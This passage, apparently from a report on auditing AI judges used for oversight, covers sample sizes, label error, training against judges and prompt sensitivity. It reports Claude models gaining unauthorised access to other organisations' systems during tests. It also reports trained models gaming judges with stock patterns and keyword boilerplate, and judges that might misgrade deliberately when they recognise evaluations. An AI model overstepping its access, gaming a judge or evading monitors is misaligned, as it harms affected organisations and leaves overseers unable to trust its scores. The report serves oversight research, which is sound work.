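| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 2,500 hours |

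The judge's true error rate may be well below the 1% upper limit, but the auditor has no evidence of that. A single mistake in the 300 items would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

An audit for oversight needs to test the judge on bad outputs, because the dangerous error is passing one. If one transcript in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no bad ones, and a judge that passed everything would then get a perfect score. Finding 300 bad transcripts by random sampling would take about 300,000 labels.

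An audit of a judge's verdicts can't reveal that relevant transcripts never reached the judge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that relied on a search by AI agents. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and this set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the set only while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

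Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four known incidents about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since they all came from tests built by the same partner.

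Few developers could afford to label 30,000 bad outputs, but they can add a second check. If the judge misses 1% of bad outputs and the second check misses 1% of those, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If the two checks fail independently, an auditor needs only about 300 bad outputs to test each one. But even judges from different developers make some of the same errors. If the second check misses half of the bad outputs that the judge misses, 1 in 200 gets past both.

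### Outputs that experts can't grade reliably

The rule of three also assumes that the gold labels are correct. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had two graduate-level annotators decide whether a model's answers to questions about videos matched the known answers. The annotators agreed on 85% of 200 answers from one dataset and 86% of 200 from another. If every answer has one right label, one annotator is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate was at least 7%. The task was fairly easy, since they had the correct answer in front of them. A perfect judge scored against labels with that error rate would appear to make about 21 mistakes in 300 items.

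Some tasks are much harder to label than others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports how well human annotators agreed with each other on two datasets. Kappa was 0.920 for PandaLM, a set of comparisons on many subjects, but only 0.562 for answers to technical-support questions. Against the same annotators, the best AI judges scored 0.753 on PandaLM and 0.620 on the technical questions. PandaLM leaves clear room for a better judge, but on the technical questions the judge already agrees with the annotators slightly more than they agree with each other, so a higher score might only mean that a new judge copies more of their mistakes.

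The outputs that most need oversight may be the hardest to label. A long proof or a large code change can contain an error that no available expert would find in a reasonable time. If only the judge finds it, the auditor counts the finding as a false alarm, so a judge that is better than the experts can look worse than one that misses the same errors they do.

An auditor can get around this by planting a specific flaw in work that is very probably sound and recording its location. The right verdict is then known even if no expert could have found the flaw. Giving the same work to experts also shows how often they miss such flaws. If they catch 60 out of 100 and the judge catches 80, the judge is better at finding planted flaws, although it might have scored poorly on agreement with expert labels. But people tend to plant the kinds of error they already understand, and a strong model's own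 errors may be stranger and harder to see.

On other tasks, the correct verdict becomes known only later, such as when a forecasted event does or doesn't happen, or when a software patch causes a failure after months of use. The auditor can store the judge's verdicts and score them once the outcome is clear, but the developer may have replaced the judge by then. Some failures are also never discovered, so a patch that has caused no known trouble isn't necessarily safe.

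Two experts who work separately can also provide an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one finds 30 flaws in a set of outputs, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second expert found 12 of the first expert's 30, or 40%. If the second expert also found 40% of all the flaws, then those 20 flaws are 40% of a total of about 50. Together the experts found 38, which leaves about 12 that neither noticed. The estimate is too low when some flaws are hard for everyone to find, because the overlap then consists mostly of easy ones.

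### Training against the judge

Audits usually test a judge on outputs that were not optimized to score well with it. Once a developer uses the judge's scores to select answers or train a model, the highest-scoring outputs will include many that the judge overrates.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that

judge score = quality + bias

where quality and bias are independent and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and bias has one of 0.3. An audit of average bias would find nothing, and the judge's scores would have a correlation of 0.96 with quality. If someone picks the answer with the highest score, the share of the gain that comes from bias is, on average,

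bias share = variance of bias / (variance of quality + variance of bias) = 0.09 / 1.09 ≈ 8%

Now suppose that a model learns to produce kinds of answer that were absent from the audit, and that the judge overrates some of these and underrates others. If the standard deviation of the bias rises to 1.5, the share becomes 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%. For the best-scoring of 100 answers, the average gains over a random answer are:

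| Standard deviation of bias | Gain in judge score | Gain in quality | Gain from bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.62 | 2.40 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 4.52 | 1.39 | 3.13 |

Selection raises the judge's scores much more in the second case, but the real improvement is little more than half as large. Choosing from fewer answers reduces both gains but leaves the bias share unchanged.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested LLM judges in real training. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold standard and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. They then trained three small chat models for up to 1,200 steps, using one of these judges to supply the reward, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

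When the judge gave its score without reasoning first, the chat models' scores from that judge kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. The simple model above can't produce this fall, because in it, selecting for a higher score always improves quality a little. In real training, a change that lowers quality can still raise the judge's score if it gains enough from the judge's bias.

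When Liu and colleagues read the answers of models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring, they found that the models had learned a stock pattern that impressed AI judges without doing what the user had asked. The models learned it even though the scoring prompt contained a rule meant to prevent such tricks. These judges had seemed to solve the problem because the models also got very high scores from gpt-oss-120b. A Llama model with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

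An ordinary audit would have given little warning. After fine-tuning, the judges that reasoned agreed with gpt-oss-120b only somewhat more than the others did, yet training against the two kinds of judge had very different results. The gold standard in this experiment was a model, so the falling and rising scores don't show how human graders would have rated the answers. People had to read the answers to uncover the trick.

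Changing judges after training may not expose the problem either. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites work by Zhou, who trained Qwen3 models on school maths problems using verdicts from an AI judge that did not see the correct answers. The judge's pass rate rose while accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers. The paper itself found that models learned to game weaker judges faster than stronger ones from the same family, so a stronger judge may at least delay the problem.

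The same thing can happen without any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated system that repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to improve its score from a judge. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and the system arrived at a prompt that made the agent open every explanation with meaningless boilerplate full of them, which raised the score.

The best protection is to keep collecting gold labels during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) does this for maths problems. Every ten steps, the model in training answers 100 problems twice, and the researchers count how many wrong answers of each type the judge accepts. They subtract the rate at the start of training so that the judge's original mistakes don't count as gaming.

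They also try to predict before training which of the judge's flaws the model will exploit. As a check, they built a judge that accepted any answer written outside the usual answer box. In one run, the model began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another, the model produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it. An auditor who wants to know which flaws are dangerous should therefore also measure how often the model's outputs trigger them.

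Experts have to label open-ended work, but about 100 labels per group are enough to detect gaming that raises scores by 20 points or more. It makes sense to include some of the highest-scoring outputs, since the judge's bias is likely to be greatest there.

### A new version, prompt or domain

An audit tests one version of a judge, with one prompt, on particular kinds of work. Yang, Hou and Yang (a different team from the one that tested pairs of equal quality) changed only the judge. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on the same fixed answers across four datasets.

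Most upgrades made no reliable difference to accuracy. After correction for 18 tests, only two upgrades between neighbouring versions made a significant difference, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. The benefit of a larger model also depended on the data. Qwen3 32B was about 21 points more accurate than Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar but one point less accurate on PandaLM.

A judge's verdicts can change a lot between versions even if its accuracy stays the same. Two versions that are each right on 85% of pairs could disagree on as many as 30% of them, and the new version's mistakes could favour a different author. Biases persisted in the stronger judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of those from the MiniMax releases, with the newest release, M2.7, at the top of that range.

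The software around a judge can also matter. In an experiment where two judges debated each answer, the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points during the debates, but the program hadn't logged how often it used this default, so Yang and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debates.

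Small changes to the prompt can also have large effects. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi gave their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, four worked examples before each verdict. With two "yes" and two "no" examples, or one "yes" and three "no", its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human consensus. With three "yes" and one "no", it accepted 86.0% of answers on one dataset, compared with 56.5% for the humans. Its specificity was only 24%, compared with 54% to 62% for the other sets of examples.

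On the second dataset, the same examples raised acceptance to 83.0%, compared with a human consensus of 63.5%. The balance of verdicts may not explain the whole effect, because the only set that leaned towards "yes" also had a different mix of question types. Larger judges may be less sensitive to the choice of examples. But the generated answers were identical throughout, so the results of an audit using one set of examples would have been badly wrong for the same judge using another set.

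An audit result can also fail to hold on new data. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the developers adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels on 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched only 51.9%. If its verdicts on the first 15 stayed the same, it matched about 41% of the other 39. Tuning the prompt on such a small set probably explains part of the drop, but 12 out of 15 was weak evidence anyway, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%.

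Repeating an audit takes much less work than the first one did. The old outputs haven't changed, so their gold labels are still valid, and the new judge only has to grade them. The auditor can also run both versions of the judge on new outputs and have experts label only those on which the verdicts differ. Those labels show which version is more accurate, since the outputs on which the versions agree add equally to both scores. Measuring how accurate either version is requires labels on the other outputs too.

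### Deliberate misgrading

An audit for non-strategic bias doesn't test whether a judge would misgrade on purpose. A judge with a reason to mislead its overseers could grade fairly whenever it recognised a test, and its results would look the same as an honest judge's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that Anthropic's models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. METR (2026) raised a similar concern in March about Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, disagreeing mainly over how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The usual response is to use a judge too weak for such deception, like the "trusted" models in the first section, and to make the tests resemble its normal work as closely as possible.

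### How METR weighed Anthropic's evidence

The August report shows how a developer combines evidence of this kind into a case about catastrophic risk. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. It also describes tests of the automated monitoring and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review is an extreme case of a model judging its own developer's work, and no gold label exists to check it against.

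Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

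An audit of a judge can miss a serious flaw, so a pass doesn't rule one out. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a judge has a serious flaw. If the audit would detect that flaw 95% of the time and never fails a sound judge, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%. With a detection rate of only 60%, a pass lowers it to about 4%, which may still be too high when the judge is the main safeguard.

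A safety argument that relies on the agents' limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model. A mediocre judge may be acceptable while the agents it monitors can't do much damage. If the developer upgrades the agents and keeps the judge, the old audit results may still be accurate, but missing a harmful transcript is more dangerous.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions didn't change. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on risks from automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

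Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. If an AI judge supplied the training rewards or the benchmark scores, its biases could affect the results that outside reviewers rely on.

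### Why an audited judge may still be worth using

Without an AI judge, a careful expert would rarely read everything. At five minutes each, the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed would take one person about 767,000 hours, or roughly 380 years of full-time work. Human reviewers also make mistakes, as the annotators did on the video questions even though they had only short answers to check.

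Suppose that 100 of a million transcripts are bad, that human reviewers have time to read 10,000, and that they recognise 90% of the bad ones they see. If they read a random sample, they will find 0.9 bad transcripts on average. Now suppose a judge reads all million first, flags half of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The humans then have about 10,000 flagged transcripts to read, and they find about 45 bad ones. That is 50 times as many as in the random sample for the same amount of human work, even though the judge missed half of the bad transcripts.

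The benefit depends heavily on how often the judge raises false alarms. In the programming study by Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly rejected about 16% of the valid comments. At that rate, the judge would flag about 162,000 transcripts. If the reviewers read 10,000 of these at random, they would find about three bad ones, which is still three times as many as without the judge.

A judge's average bias can be small and known, like the 0.1 points out of 10 that Anthropic measured for Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer can allow for a bias of that size when setting the threshold for human review, and can repeat the test whenever the judge changes. The same test is harder to run on people, who may remember a transcript when they see it again under another name.

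In the example with 1% false alarms, 50 bad transcripts remain among the roughly 990,000 that the judge passed, or about 1 in 20,000. A random check of 300 passed transcripts would almost certainly find none of them. The developer would learn more by planting 300 bad transcripts in the stream and counting how many the judge flags, as long as the planted transcripts resemble the real bad ones.
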